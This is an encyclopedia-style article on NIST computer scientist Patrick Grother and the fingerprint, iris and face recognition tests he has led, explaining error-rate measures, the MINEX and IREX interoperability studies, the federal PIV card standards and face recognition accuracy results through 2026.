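# Patrick Grother and biometric testing at NIST

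## Grother's career and the measures used in biometric tests

Patrick Grother is a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where he is lead scientist for biometric standards and testing. A biometric is a bodily trait, such as a fingerprint, iris or face, that a machine can use to recognise a person. Grother has spent about three decades measuring how well machines do this. According to Terrapinn's *Patrick Grother* (2026), a conference biography, the programmes he directs are the world's largest public independent tests of face and iris recognition.

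NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops standards and methods of measurement but does not regulate. It publishes an algorithm's error rates, and the buyer decides whether they are low enough. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson for a NIST symposium, lists "non-regulatory" among the agency's strengths, alongside "unbiased" and "industry focused".

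In the 2020 Biometric Update interview *NIST's Patrick Grother on bias, biometrics evolution and plans to test face*, Grother said the tests have two audiences, the companies that write the algorithms and the customers, including government agencies, that buy them. He said NIST does not average its results across algorithms because "the average is not a meaningful number." An airport runs one algorithm, and only that algorithm's errors matter to it. Grother acknowledged that critics sometimes find NIST's reports too technical, and he responded by adding explanatory material while leaving the technical content as it was.

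### Training, early research and posts

Grother has an M.S. in computer science from Imperial College, London, according to the National Academies' *Speaker Biographies*. His oldest papers in *BibTeX records* from dblp, a computer science bibliography, date from 1994 to 1997 and are about machines that read handwritten characters and classify fingerprints. Around 1999 he and his colleagues turned to optical correlation, which compares fingerprints by passing light through a filter made from stored prints. Skin stretches when a finger presses on a surface, so in 2000 they tested filters that tolerate the distortion, using a set of 55 fingers, according to abstracts in NIST's *Search Publications by*.

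After the attacks of September 2001, Congress used the Patriot Act and the Enhanced Border Security Act to order a study of biometrics for checking visa applicants. Government Technology's *Biometrics Needed* reported that NIST tested fingerprint matching on 1.2 million prints from 620,000 people. NIST also ran a large face recognition test. It then recommended taking at least two fingerprints from each applicant and using face and fingerprints together to verify identities. From 2002, Grother's publications are mostly about the statistics of recognition, at first for faces and for gait (the way a person walks). A 2004 paper with his NIST colleague P. Jonathon Phillips concerns how recognition performs in large populations.

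NIST listed Grother as a computer scientist in 2003. By 2013 he was its biometric testing project leader (NIST, 2013), and in 2020 his title was supervisory computer scientist. Since 2018 he has also chaired the international committee that writes biometric standards. His group is in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and the closing slide of *Biometrics for Digital Identity* (Grother, 2025) lists five colleagues: Mei Ngan, Kayee Hanaoka, Austin Hom, Joyce Yang and Jim Matey.

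Grother's own programmes at NIST are those for irises and faces. He also built and led MINEX, a test of fingerprint templates, but Gregory Fiumara, at NIST since 2008, now leads the agency's fingerprint evaluations, according to NIST's *Gregory Fiumara (Fed)*. Grother was still running the iris and face programmes in June 2026. *Speaker List/Agenda for June 25, 2026 IEG General, Annual Meeting* (Matey, 2026), a draft agenda for a meeting of iris specialists, lists him as reporting on the status of IREX, the iris programme, and giving the closing remarks. *Session 1 — Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026) records that he spoke for NIST on 26 June at a computing meeting at UNC Charlotte, on "Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?" Those two talks are the latest dated evidence of him in the post.

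### Honours

Grother has shared three Gold Medals from the Department of Commerce. NIST named him and ten colleagues from his laboratory as recipients of the 2003 medal. The Biometrics Institute's biography of him, *Face Recognition Performance Workshop*, attributes that medal to work on biometrics in border control. The 2007 medal went to ten people for the standards and test programmes behind Homeland Security Presidential Directive 12, which led to the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, a common identity card for US federal staff.

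Accounts of the 2020 medal differ a little. Both conference biographies connect it with defining and measuring demographic effects, the differences in error rates between groups of people. NIST's *2020 Gold Medal Award* praises the group more broadly, for "catalyzing continuous dramatic improvement in face recognition technology", and does not single out demographics. This citation, which was written to praise, credits NIST with causing the improvement as well as measuring it. Face recognition did improve enormously in those years, but it is hard to say how much the testing added, because developers were also adopting neural networks, which would have cut errors with or without a government test.

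Two of his other honours are for standards work. In 2009, Grother received the International Electrotechnical Commission's 1906 Award, which goes to experts who contribute to its standards. In 2013, the American National Standards Institute gave him its Edward Lohse Information Technology Medal for helping the world's standards bodies cooperate. NIST cited his support for standards on exchanging biometric data and on testing performance.

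In 2023 Grother won the career achievement award of the Federal Identity Forum and Expo (FedID), a conference on identity technology in government. AFCEA's *Fed ID Award Winners* cites his thirty years of work, the biometric standards for the PIV card, and his role since 2003 as the main face recognition expert for the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. It also calls his face tests a "gold standard". This praise is reasonable evidence of his reputation among those who give such awards, but not of the accuracy of anything he tested.

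### Scores and thresholds

A recognition algorithm reduces each photograph to a template, a compact set of data, then compares the templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system declares a match. Checking whether two samples come from the same person, as a border gate does when it compares a traveller with a passport photograph, is called one-to-one comparison, or verification.

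The score is not a probability, and it means nothing outside the algorithm that produced it. Some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others go into the thousands. Grother and colleagues illustrate this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, which they gave to four algorithms:

| Year | Developer | Score | False match rate at that score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
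| 2014 | Cogent | 2,521 | 0.48 | no match |
| 2014 | NEC | 0.562 | 0.002 | no match |
| 2021 | Idemia | 7,438.78 | below 0.0000005 | match |
| 2022 | Paravision | 0.38308 | below 0.0000005 | match |

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly declares to be matches. It provides a common scale for algorithms whose raw scores can't be compared directly. NEC's score of 0.562 is higher than Paravision's 0.383 but is much weaker evidence of a match. With the threshold set at NEC's score, one pair of strangers in 500 would match, compared with fewer than one pair in two million at Paravision's.

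To compare algorithms fairly, the tester runs each one on a very large number of pairs of images of different people and finds the threshold at which, say, one pair in a million matches. The tester then runs pairs of images of the same person. The share that score below the threshold, and are therefore wrongly rejected, is the false non-match rate (FNMR). Measuring rare errors takes a lot of data. Ten thousand people with one photograph each make about 50 million pairs of different people, and at an FMR of one in a million, only about 50 of those would falsely match.

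Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Suppose a million travellers pass through a gate and 0.1% of them, a thousand people, carry somebody else's passport. With an FMR of one in a thousand and an FNMR of 0.2%, about one impostor gets through and the gate wrongly stops about 2,000 honest travellers. If a stricter threshold cuts the FMR to one in 100,000 but raises the FNMR to 1%, the gate will almost certainly catch every impostor, but it will stop nearly 10,000 honest travellers. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed impostor could do and how many staff are available to deal with the queue. NIST leaves that choice to the system's owner.

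The example makes the gate look more secure than it is, because an FMR normally applies to strangers paired at random, and a sensible impostor would borrow the passport of someone who looks similar. Grother's 2025 slides include a comparison of Mei Ngan with her sister. Algorithms from Idemia and Paravision both declared a match, with scores that fewer than one random pair in two million would reach.

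A claim that an algorithm is "99.5% accurate" is not very informative on its own. Grother and colleagues suggest asking at what false accept rate the developer measured the accuracy and, if the figure comes from a database search, how big the database was.

### Searching a database

One-to-many search, or identification, looks for an unknown person among everyone enrolled in a database. The algorithm scores a sample from that person against the enrolled templates and returns a list of candidates. In an example from the NIST slides, Addis heads the list with a score of 0.82, Bob comes second with 0.44, and three other people score between 0.30 and 0.38. The system reports only Addis at a threshold of 0.5, both Addis and Bob at 0.4, and nobody at 0.9. If the person in the photograph is Addis, a threshold of 0.9 causes a false negative, a failure to match two samples of the same person. If the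 person was never enrolled, a threshold of 0.5 causes a false positive, a match between two different people.

The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for unenrolled people that return a match. Police investigators often search without a threshold and look through the top of the candidate list. Such a search always returns somebody, whether or not the right person is in the database, and a human examiner makes the final decision.

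A larger database gives more chances for a false positive. Take an algorithm with an FMR of one in a million, assume that every comparison is independent of the others, and search for someone who is not enrolled in a database of a million people. The chance that a single comparison goes right is 1 − 10⁻⁶. The chance that all million go right is that number multiplied by itself a million times, so the chance of at least one false match is

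1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. An error rate that sounds negligible at a passport gate would make most such searches go wrong. With 10,000 people enrolled the chance is only about 1%, and with 12 million it is practically certain. The sum also works backwards. One NIST test holds the false positive rate at 1% of searches in a database of 1.6 million, and under the same assumption that would require an FMR of about one in 160 million.

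Real search algorithms need not scale this way. The comparisons in a search are not independent, because they all use the same search photograph, and some photographs or faces attract far more false matches than others. Suppose one person in ten has an FMR of one in 100,000 against strangers and everyone else has an FMR of zero. The average is still one in a million. In a database of a million, nearly every search for someone in the first group gives a false match and no other search does, so the overall rate is about 10%, where the simple formula gives 63%. Developers can also design a search to do more than a series of one-to-one comparisons. For example, it can adjust each score based on the other scores on the list, which can hold down false positives as the database grows. Testers can therefore reliably measure how an algorithm behaves in a large database only by running it on one.

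Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that in October 2026 NIST began requiring new entrants to its one-to-many face test to first reach a set standard of accuracy in one-to-one verification.

### What a test on stored images can measure

Most of NIST's face and iris figures come from technology tests, in which the tester runs software on a fixed collection of stored images. These tests are cheap, can use millions of images, and are fair because every algorithm is run on the same images. The alternatives are scenario tests, in which volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of an airport or office, and operational tests, in which testers observe a system in real use. Cost and time limit a scenario test to hundreds of people. In an operational test, nobody knows for certain which users are impostors, so false matches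 can go unnoticed.

Technology testing leaves out the camera and the human operator. Grother and colleagues compare two airport cameras. One has no face detector or quality check, so it accepts every picture. Its failure-to-capture rate is zero, but poor pictures reach the matching software and raise the false non-match rate (FNMR). The other checks each picture and rejects some, which lowers the FNMR but turns some of the matching errors into capture failures. A test that begins with stored images measures only the matching errors, so the second camera would look better even if it had failed to capture many more travellers.

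## Fingerprint and iris tests and the standards behind them

Grother's fingerprint and iris tests measured how much accuracy is lost with interoperability, the ability of one supplier's product to use data made by another's. Without interoperability, a government that stores ten million people's fingerprints as templates in one supplier's private format can read them only with that supplier's software. If the supplier raises its prices, the government can switch only if it kept the original images or is willing to fingerprint everybody again. Data on identity cards must also be usable by other agencies that bought their readers from other companies.

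### How MINEX works

Most fingerprint software looks for minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. A 2004 US standard, INCITS 378, defines a common template that records the position, angle and type of each minutia. The template for a typical finger takes up about 300 bytes. The standard fixes the file layout, but each company writes its own software for finding the minutiae, and two programs can find different points in the same print.

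The Minutiae Interoperability Exchange Test (MINEX) measures how much this matters. According to NIST's *MINEX04 Homepage*, the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security co-sponsored the original study, which ran from 2004 to 2006. Fourteen companies submitted software to make and match standard templates, along with versions that used their own proprietary templates as a baseline.

In each comparison, one program makes a template when the person enrols, another makes a template when the person comes back, and a matcher compares the two. Any of the 14 companies could supply any of these three programs, which gives 14³, or 2,744, combinations. The data, described in *Minutiae Interoperability Exchange Test (MINEX)* (Grother, 2007), were index fingerprints from four collections, which provided about 493,000 comparisons of the same person and 976,000 of different people. Running all of these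 through every combination took about 4 billion comparisons, and the other template formats brought the total to 4.4 billion.

The table below shows the false non-match rates (FNMRs) that NIST reported for three of the companies, using one finger and a threshold that gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. The company that supplied the matcher also made the template for the returning user.

| Enrolment template made by | NEC matcher | Sagem Morpho matcher | Cogent matcher |
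|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 1.29% | 2.05% | 3.00% |
| Sagem Morpho | 3.16% | 1.40% | 2.07% |
| Cogent | 4.17% | 2.25% | 1.36% |

Grother labelled the companies only by letter, but they can be identified from the figures on the diagonal, which match the published results for each company's own templates. Every company did best with its own templates. An agency that enrolled staff with Cogent's software and then bought NEC's readers would wrongly reject 4.17% of its staff, about three times as many as if it had stayed with Cogent.

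### The cost of a standard template

The standard template usually reduced accuracy somewhat, even when the supplier stayed the same. Grother, McCabe and colleagues (2006), in *MINEX Performance and Interoperability of the INCITS 378 Fingerprint Template*, reported that NEC's one-finger FNMR rose from 0.47% with its proprietary template to 1.29% with the standard one, and Cogent's rose from 0.89% to 1.36%. But Bioscrypt's rate was 2.25% with either template, and Innovatrics did better with the standard template than with its own.

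Using two fingers more than made up for the loss. With standard templates from both index fingers, NEC's FNMR fell to 0.07%, well below its rate with one finger and its proprietary format. A richer version of the standard template, which adds a few landmarks of the overall pattern and the number of ridges between minutiae, performed much like the basic one.

Software that made good templates was not necessarily good at matching them, so Grother and colleagues concluded that NIST should certify template makers and matchers separately. With two fingers and a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, the best matcher had a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 1% on templates from 13 of the 14 companies. The number of products that work together depends on how strict the buyer is about errors. In *Minutiae Interoperability Exchange Test (MINEX 04)*, Wilson looked for the largest group in which every pairing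 had an FNMR of 1% or less. The group had eight template makers and six matchers on one of the better collections of prints, but only three template makers and two matchers on a poorer one.

Grother also tried to explain the losses. For each template maker, he used about 72,000 templates to map where on the image the software tended to find minutiae. Some of the maps had regular patterns that real fingers would not produce, a sign that the software was misplacing points, perhaps by rounding their positions to a grid. He then fitted a statistical model to the extra FNMR that a matcher has with other companies' templates, compared with its own. In the table above, for example, NEC's matcher has an extra FNMR of 4.17 − 1.29 = 2.88 percentage points with Cogent's templates.

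The model used the irregularity of each program's minutiae map and the overlap between the areas where the two programs find minutiae. These explained about half the variation in the extra error, or 60% once Grother allowed for differences between matchers. He called the model imperfect, partly because it ignored disagreements about angles. But it supports his main point, that a template can follow the file format exactly, and so pass a check of the format alone, yet still contain badly placed minutiae.

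### The federal identity card

The largest use of these results was in the PIV card for federal staff and contractors. NIST Special Publication 800-76 specifies the card's biometric data. NIST at first planned to store fingerprint images, but they took about 7 kilobytes per finger, too much to read quickly in 2004. A standard template took about 0.4 kilobytes. The card therefore holds templates of two fingers, which the cardholder releases by entering a PIN.

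MINEX became part of the buying process. For its software to qualify, a company had to show that every qualified matcher could read its templates with an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 1%, using two fingers. Matchers had to do equally well with every qualified company's templates. By February 2007, 16 template makers and 12 matchers had passed. NIST's *MINEX Evaluation Results* reports a sample of 125,000 genuine comparisons, enough to be 95% certain that the true rate is below 1% when the measured rate is below 0.954%.

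An FMR of 1% is lax for a security card. MINEX III replaced the earlier continuing test in 2015 and added a stricter rule. According to NIST's *MINEX III*, a matcher must now also have an FNMR of 2% or less with one finger at an FMR of one in 10,000. This rule applies only when a company matches its own templates, so a card and a reader from different companies still have to meet only the older standard.

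NIST was still running MINEX III in November 2026 and had added a new result on 22 October. The leading entries had two-finger FNMRs of about 0.02% or less across different companies' products, at an FMR of 1%. With one finger and its own templates, Idemia's software reached 0.18% at an FMR of one in 10,000. The best comparable figure in 2006 was 1.29%, at a looser FMR of 1%. The test data have changed since then, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it. Grother warned in 2007 that MINEX was never meant to predict error rates in real-world access control.

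AFCEA calls Grother the "lead developer" of the card's biometric standards, which fits the later work better than the earlier. *Biometric Data Specification for Personal Identity Verification* (Wilson, Grother and Chandramouli, 2006) set out the original rules, and Charles Wilson directed both that edition and its 2007 update. Grother was the first author of the 2013 revision, *Biometric Specifications for Personal Identity Verification* (Grother, Salamon and Chandramouli). It added iris and face data, which help people whose fingerprints are hard to read, and it let agencies have the card itself compare fingerprints. In 2007, Grother and Wayne Salamon had planned MINEX II, a separate test of matching on the card.

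While that revision was being drafted, some companies wanted to store proprietary data alongside the standard minutiae. Grother and Salamon (2012), in *Biometric Specifications for Personal Identity Verification*, objected that a supplier could then save space by putting only three minutiae in the standard part. The card would technically conform, but only that supplier's readers would work well with it. The draft also excluded swipe sensors, which are cheap and read a finger as it slides past. According to comments sent to NIST, false rejections were 2.5 to 8 times the normal rate when one print came from a swipe sensor and the other from a flat one.

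### Irises and the case for images

NIST started the Iris Exchange programme (IREX) in late 2007, partly to find out what iris data a card could hold. It took a different approach from MINEX. There was no standard iris template, and *IREX I* (Grother, Tabassi and colleagues, 2009) recommended that agencies exchange small standard images instead. Many companies' templates were about as large as a well-compressed image, so a standard template would have saved little space. An image also lets each company extract the features it chooses.

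Grother wrote the IREX I report with Elham Tabassi, George Quinn and Wayne Salamon. Ten organisations submitted 19 software implementations. The software first converted a raw 640 by 480 pixel camera image into one of several proposed formats, such as an image cropped closely around the iris or one cropped with the surrounding areas masked out. Matching software then made a proprietary template from that image and compared it with other templates. NIST varied the format and the amount of compression and recorded the errors.

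A raw iris image occupies about 300 kilobytes. The team found that about 3 kilobytes was enough for one-to-one comparison, but recommended about 30 kilobytes for one-to-many search, where damage from heavy compression could cause false matches. For comparison, passport face images took up about 15 to 20 kilobytes. Grother told Route Fifty (2009) that the algorithms "are not tolerant of too much cropping", and the team recommended leaving a margin of at least 0.6 iris radii at the sides and 0.2 above and below.

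One proposed format, which resampled the eye along circles around its centre, produced far more errors than the cropped pictures, even when one company's software handled every step. The team advised leaving it out of the international standard for iris images, ISO/IEC 19794-6. They also advised against ordinary JPEG compression, which divides a picture into blocks and produced false matches, and preferred the newer JPEG 2000.

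Exchanging images largely avoided the problem MINEX had found. Accuracy depended mostly on the matcher, and it made little difference whether the same company prepared and matched the image. This is unsurprising, because cropping a picture of an eye consistently is easier than agreeing on the exact position of dozens of minutiae.

### Searching for an iris in a database

NIST next studied image quality, in IREX II, and then one-to-many search, in IREX III. Grother, Quinn and colleagues' *IREX III* (2012) describes the first independent public test of iris search, which covered 92 algorithms and a database of more than 2.2 million people. Nextgov's *NIST tests accuracy in iris recognition for identification* (2012) reported that the best algorithms missed fewer than 2.5% of the people they should have found, and the worst missed 20% or more. SecureIDNews' *NIST* gave success rates of 90% to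 99%, which implies miss rates of 1% to 10%. The two reports may describe different thresholds, or one may cover searches with one eye and the other searches with two.

Nextgov also reported that iris searches missed about a tenth as many people as searches with a single face photograph. That comparison predates the large improvements in face recognition, so it is of little use to an agency choosing between the two now.

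In the next round, *IREX IV* (2013), Quinn, Grother, Mei Ngan and James Matey tested 66 algorithms from 12 companies and universities. They told developers in advance how heavily each kind of error would count, to see whether they could tune their software accordingly. NIST reported that some algorithms could search 1.6 million people in under a second on a single processor core and miss fewer than 1.5% of those enrolled. Using both eyes halved the misses but made searches take three to four times as long. The best algorithms failed almost exclusively on poor pictures, in which the eye was closed, turned away or badly rotated. Better cameras and more careful operators would reduce those errors more than better matching software would.

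Quinn also led the work on *IREX IX Part One, Performance of Iris Recognition Algorithms* (Quinn, Matey and Grother, 2018). The programme then became a continuing test, IREX X. Biometric Update's *Idemia iris recognition algorithm tops leaderboard in NIST biometric accuracy testing* reported an early result. Using one eye, Idemia's algorithm missed 0.51% of the people it should have found among 500,000, with false positives in 1% of searches. The search took 30 seconds, which per person enrolled is nearly a hundred times as long as the fast searches of 2013. The conditions were not identical, but the difference fits Grother's later remark that iris recognition had slowed down a great deal.

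He made that remark in a 2024 webinar, covered in Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*. He said NIST would start IREX XI, a test of one-to-one iris comparison that would be easier for university groups to enter and could cover noisy or low-resolution images. NIST also planned to double its database for iris search, add a set of difficult images and devise a measure that combined speed with accuracy. It is unclear how much of this has happened. The one-to-one test is not on Matey's draft agenda for June 2026. An Idemia researcher has half an hour on that agenda to discuss small file sizes, so researchers are still discussing the question that IREX I took up in 2007.

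### Grother's work on international standards

MINEX and IREX supplied evidence to the committees that write biometric standards. The main international one is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 37, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Grother chairs it, and his Terrapinn biography still listed him as chair in April 2026. The biography also credits him with editing five ISO standards but does not name them.

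Grother is closely tied to ISO/IEC 19795-4, a standard on testing interoperability that AFCEA calls "his". The standard, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2008), gives procedures for finding a group of products that work together and for testing a new product against an existing group. MINEX does both. The first MINEX report came out two years before the standard, so MINEX probably influenced the standard more than the standard influenced MINEX, although AFCEA describes MINEX as an instance of the standard.

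Grother has therefore helped write the method for testing interoperability, run tests that use it, and set the rules that decide which products federal agencies may buy. His involvement in all three made it easy to turn a test result into a requirement, as happened with the PIV card. It also means a mistaken assumption could pass from one stage to the next without an outsider questioning it. Public comment on drafts provides some protection, as do votes by national standards bodies.

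Standards committees have not extended the fingerprint approach to other traits. In slides from May 2025, Grother described standard templates for faces and irises as technically feasible but "rejected by industry". The iris template could use the iris code devised by John Daugman of Cambridge University. For faces, Grother listed the industry's reasons as "not needed" and "impedes innovation".

The innovation argument is fairly strong for faces. A modern face template is a list of numbers produced by a particular neural network, and a common template would tie every company to much the same network. The claim that standard templates are unnecessary depends on images being small enough to store, and they increasingly are. The slides list 2-kilobyte iris images and a standard planned for 2027 for 1-kilobyte face images, which would fit in a printed QR code.

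Companies also have a commercial reason to object, which the slides do not mention, because a supplier is easier to replace if its rivals can read its templates. Grother's slides weaken the privacy case for preferring templates to images. He reports that an attacker with the right training data can rebuild a usable face from a template, and that fewer than 20% of such attempts fail. A buyer worried about being tied to one supplier can avoid this by keeping the images, since a new supplier can then make new templates from them without calling people back to be captured again.

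## The face recognition tests

The face recognition industry never agreed on a common template, so NIST tests each company's software as a whole, from photograph to similarity score. Unlike in MINEX, it does not have to try every pairing of different companies' products. The tests measure how often each algorithm makes mistakes on collections of photographs that have grown from tens of thousands of people to more than 12 million.

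### From FRVT 2002 to a continuous test

In the early 1990s many developers reported almost perfect face recognition on small sets of photographs, and nobody could compare their results. A US government programme called FERET then introduced a shared collection of photographs and a common test, which ran in three rounds between 1994 and 1997. *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) sets out the principles behind FERET and the NIST tests that followed. The tester should be independent of the developers, keep the test photographs secret and publish the method. The test should not be so easy that every algorithm does well, or so hard that they all fail.

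The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) began in 2000 with products from five companies. Ten companies entered the much larger FRVT 2002. P. Jonathon Phillips was the first author of its report and Grother the second. The main part of the test used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from the State Department's Mexican visa archive. In one-to-one comparison at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, the best system recognised 90% of genuine pairs with indoor photographs but only 50% outdoors.

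Searches became less accurate as the database grew. The best system put the right person first in 85% of searches of 800 people but in 73% of searches of 37,437. Its accuracy fell by two to three percentage points each time the database doubled in size. If that trend had continued, a search of 12 million people would have succeeded about half the time.

Phillips was also first author of the main paper on the 2006 test. Grother was first author of the report on the next test, in 2010, with George Quinn and Phillips. Judging by the authorship of the reports, he began leading the tests that year. NIST later made the tests continuous, so developers could send in new algorithms at any time. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017) covered the continuous one-to-one test. The one-to-many test ran in three rounds in 2018 and became continuous in autumn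 2019.

By then NIST was also testing software that analyses a face without identifying anyone. In 2023 it divided FRVT into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) to "bring clarity", according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. FRTE covered the one-to-one and one-to-many tests and a study of twins. FATE covered image quality, age estimation and the detection of spoofed or manipulated photographs. Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported that the developer Paravision welcomed the change because people often confuse age estimation with face recognition.

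### How an evaluation works

A developer first signs an agreement. For the one-to-many test, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) forbids anonymous entry and allows NIST to publish every result under the developer's name. Entry is free. The developer supplies its algorithm as a compiled library, which NIST can run without seeing how the algorithm works. Every library has to accept the same C++ commands, so NIST can run them all with one program.

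NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) lists the remaining steps for a test on video. The developer runs its library through a validation package so that NIST can check that the software gives the same output on NIST's computers as on the developer's. The developer then encrypts the library and sends NIST a download link. NIST also sets time limits, such as a median of 1.5 seconds on one processor core to make a template from a 640 by 480 pixel image in the one-to-one test.

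NIST does not train or adjust the software, and runs it on photographs that the developer has never seen. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (2018), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka used 26.6 million mugshots and similar portraits of 12.3 million people for the one-to-many test. They also used 3.2 million webcam pictures, 2.5 million press and amateur photographs, and 90,000 faces cropped from surveillance video.

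NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give a fixed false positive rate, such as one in 1,000 searches, and counts how many enrolled people the algorithm then misses. It also reports how often, without a threshold, the right person fails to come first or to appear among the first 50 candidates. It measures speed too, and publishes all the results with each algorithm named.

A developer can withdraw without a public record only before NIST receives its software, so it can't wait for the results and then suppress bad ones. NIST also publishes corrections to its mistakes. In an update to the one-to-one report, NIST (2020) corrected several months of timings that a bug had inflated.

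This procedure gives every algorithm the same photographs and prevents developers from tuning their software to them directly. But the software doesn't have to be for sale, and many entries are prototypes. A customer may be running something older, or something faster and less accurate. Most university groups do not enter.

Like other technology tests, the main face tests use recorded material and leave out cameras and operators. The 2024 video test also uses recordings, including footage shot from more than 300 metres away and from elevated platforms.

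In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) warned that algorithms behave oddly outside their "capture envelope", the range of poses, lighting and resolution they can handle. Images of two different people can get high similarity scores when the faces are only 32 by 24 pixels, and turning the head increases both false matches and false non-matches. A buyer who takes a threshold from a test on good portraits and uses it with a poor camera could therefore get many more false matches than NIST measured.

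### How accuracy has changed

NIST reused the 2002 visa photographs in 2006 and 2010. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the best algorithm's false non-match rate (FNMR) fell from 20% to 3% and then to 0.3%, according to Phillips and colleagues. Because the photographs were the same, the improvement must have come from better software. On a harder set of photographs from FBI files, the best FNMR in 2010 was still 3.8%.

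A larger change came after 2013, when developers replaced their old methods with deep neural networks. Grother and colleagues repeated the 2013 search test exactly, with mugshots of 1.6 million people:

| What counts as a miss | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Right person not in first place | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| Right person not among the first 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
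| Right person not returned at a threshold giving false positives in 0.1% of searches | 9.7% | 1.6% |

At least 28 developers now have algorithms that beat the best one from 2013. The gain was about a factor of six with a strict threshold, compared with 18 or 19 for the candidate lists.

The strict threshold mattered even more in a database of 12 million. When the team enrolled one recent photograph of each person, Microsoft's algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.45% of searches. At a threshold giving false positives in 0.1% of searches, the same algorithm missed 15.8%, and the best competitor missed 10.7%. A police force whose examiners look through candidate lists would get a miss rate close to 0.45%. An agency checking thousands of driving licence applications a day could not review every list and would have to accept roughly the miss rates found at the strict threshold.

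The data may explain part of the gap. Grother says some people are in the mugshot database under two identities, and others have a twin or sibling there. If a search finds somebody's second record, NIST counts a correct match as a false positive. NIST allows false positives in only one search in 1,000, so even a few such cases raise the threshold, and genuine matches with weak scores then fall below it.

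Accuracy was still improving quickly at the end of 2018. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), which tested 203 algorithms, reported that NEC's best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.14% of searches of 12 million people, with every available photograph of each person enrolled. In a smaller database, the lowest miss rate was 58 failures in 154,549 searches. NIST examined the remaining failures and found aged or bruised faces, but also mislabelled records, pictures of objects that were not faces, and a second face printed on a T-shirt. At error rates this low, mistakes in the data account for a noticeable share of the software's apparent errors.

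NIST nevertheless rejected the claim that recognising a face from the front was a solved problem. Many entrants did far worse than the leaders, and in 2018 error rates in some tests ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%. The leaders also gave weak scores to at least 5% of photographs, even when they ranked the right person first, and a human would have to check those matches.

### The 2026 results

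Grother returned to the question in his June 2026 talk by testing algorithms on photographs of himself. He enrolled a 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people, then used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs. A picture in shadow and one with his face turned 90 degrees from the camera both returned the portrait as the top match with a high score. In an earlier version, with algorithms from about 2023, the most extreme angle he showed was 60 degrees.

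Three photographs still gave poor results. A search with one found the portrait, but with a weak score. Only one algorithm found it with another, ranking it 15th, and with the third it did not appear in the first 50. The demonstration is vivid, but it concerns one man who was an adult in every photograph. Grother told his audience that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the enrolled photograph is not too old and the search image is unaltered and reasonably good, but those conditions exclude most of the hard cases.

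Competition at the top is now close, and there are so many categories that several companies can truthfully claim to be first in at least one. In February 2026, an algorithm that QazSmartVision had submitted at the end of 2024 still had the lowest miss rate in several categories, according to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*, described narrowing gaps in August, and IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had achieved "top performance" that month. In September, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, joined the leaders, according to Singal (2026) in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*.

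The one-to-one test may have become too easy to show which algorithms are better. ROC, an American developer, has argued that NIST should measure the FNMR at an FMR of one in 10 million or one in 100 million, though it acknowledged that this would take a lot of data. To observe about 50 false matches at the stricter rate, NIST would need about 5 billion pairs of different people. It could make these from one photograph each of 100,000 people. NIST already has far more photographs than that, so the harder problem is probably making sure that no pair shows the same person under two names.

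NIST now uses the one-to-one test to screen entries to the one-to-many test. The October 2026 entry rule that Singal reported updates an older requirement. In 2019, NIST already asked newcomers to show "high accuracy" in one-to-one comparison first. The rule lets NIST avoid running weak algorithms on searches of millions of people. It will also raise the average accuracy of new entries, even if the technology does not improve.

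### The errors that remain

In his May 2025 slides, Grother listed the remaining causes of error as very poor images, long-term ageing and children. Children's faces change fastest. In 2026 he gave results for a Clearview AI algorithm that searched border photographs of 1.6 million people. Among those enrolled as young teenagers, it missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years later. Some other algorithms did much better. Recognition worked best for people enrolled between 30 and 60.

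Twins and siblings cause false positives. An Idemia algorithm gave a pair of twins a score of 9,397 but gave two photographs of John Lennon only 6,804, so any threshold low enough to match the Lennon photographs would also match the twins. Twins and other multiple births make up about 3% of births in the United States, so a large database will contain many of them. Grother says this hampers agencies that search for people enrolled twice under different names. He thinks human examiners may do better than software on twins and siblings if the photographs are good enough.

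### Ngan, Hanaoka and the analysis of faces

Grother's closest collaborators on these tests are Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, who wrote the 2017 and 2018 reports with him. In 2020 the three shared a FedID award for "Best Educational Effort" for their work on FRVT, according to NIST's *Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan, and Kayee Hanaoka Win FedID Award* (2020).

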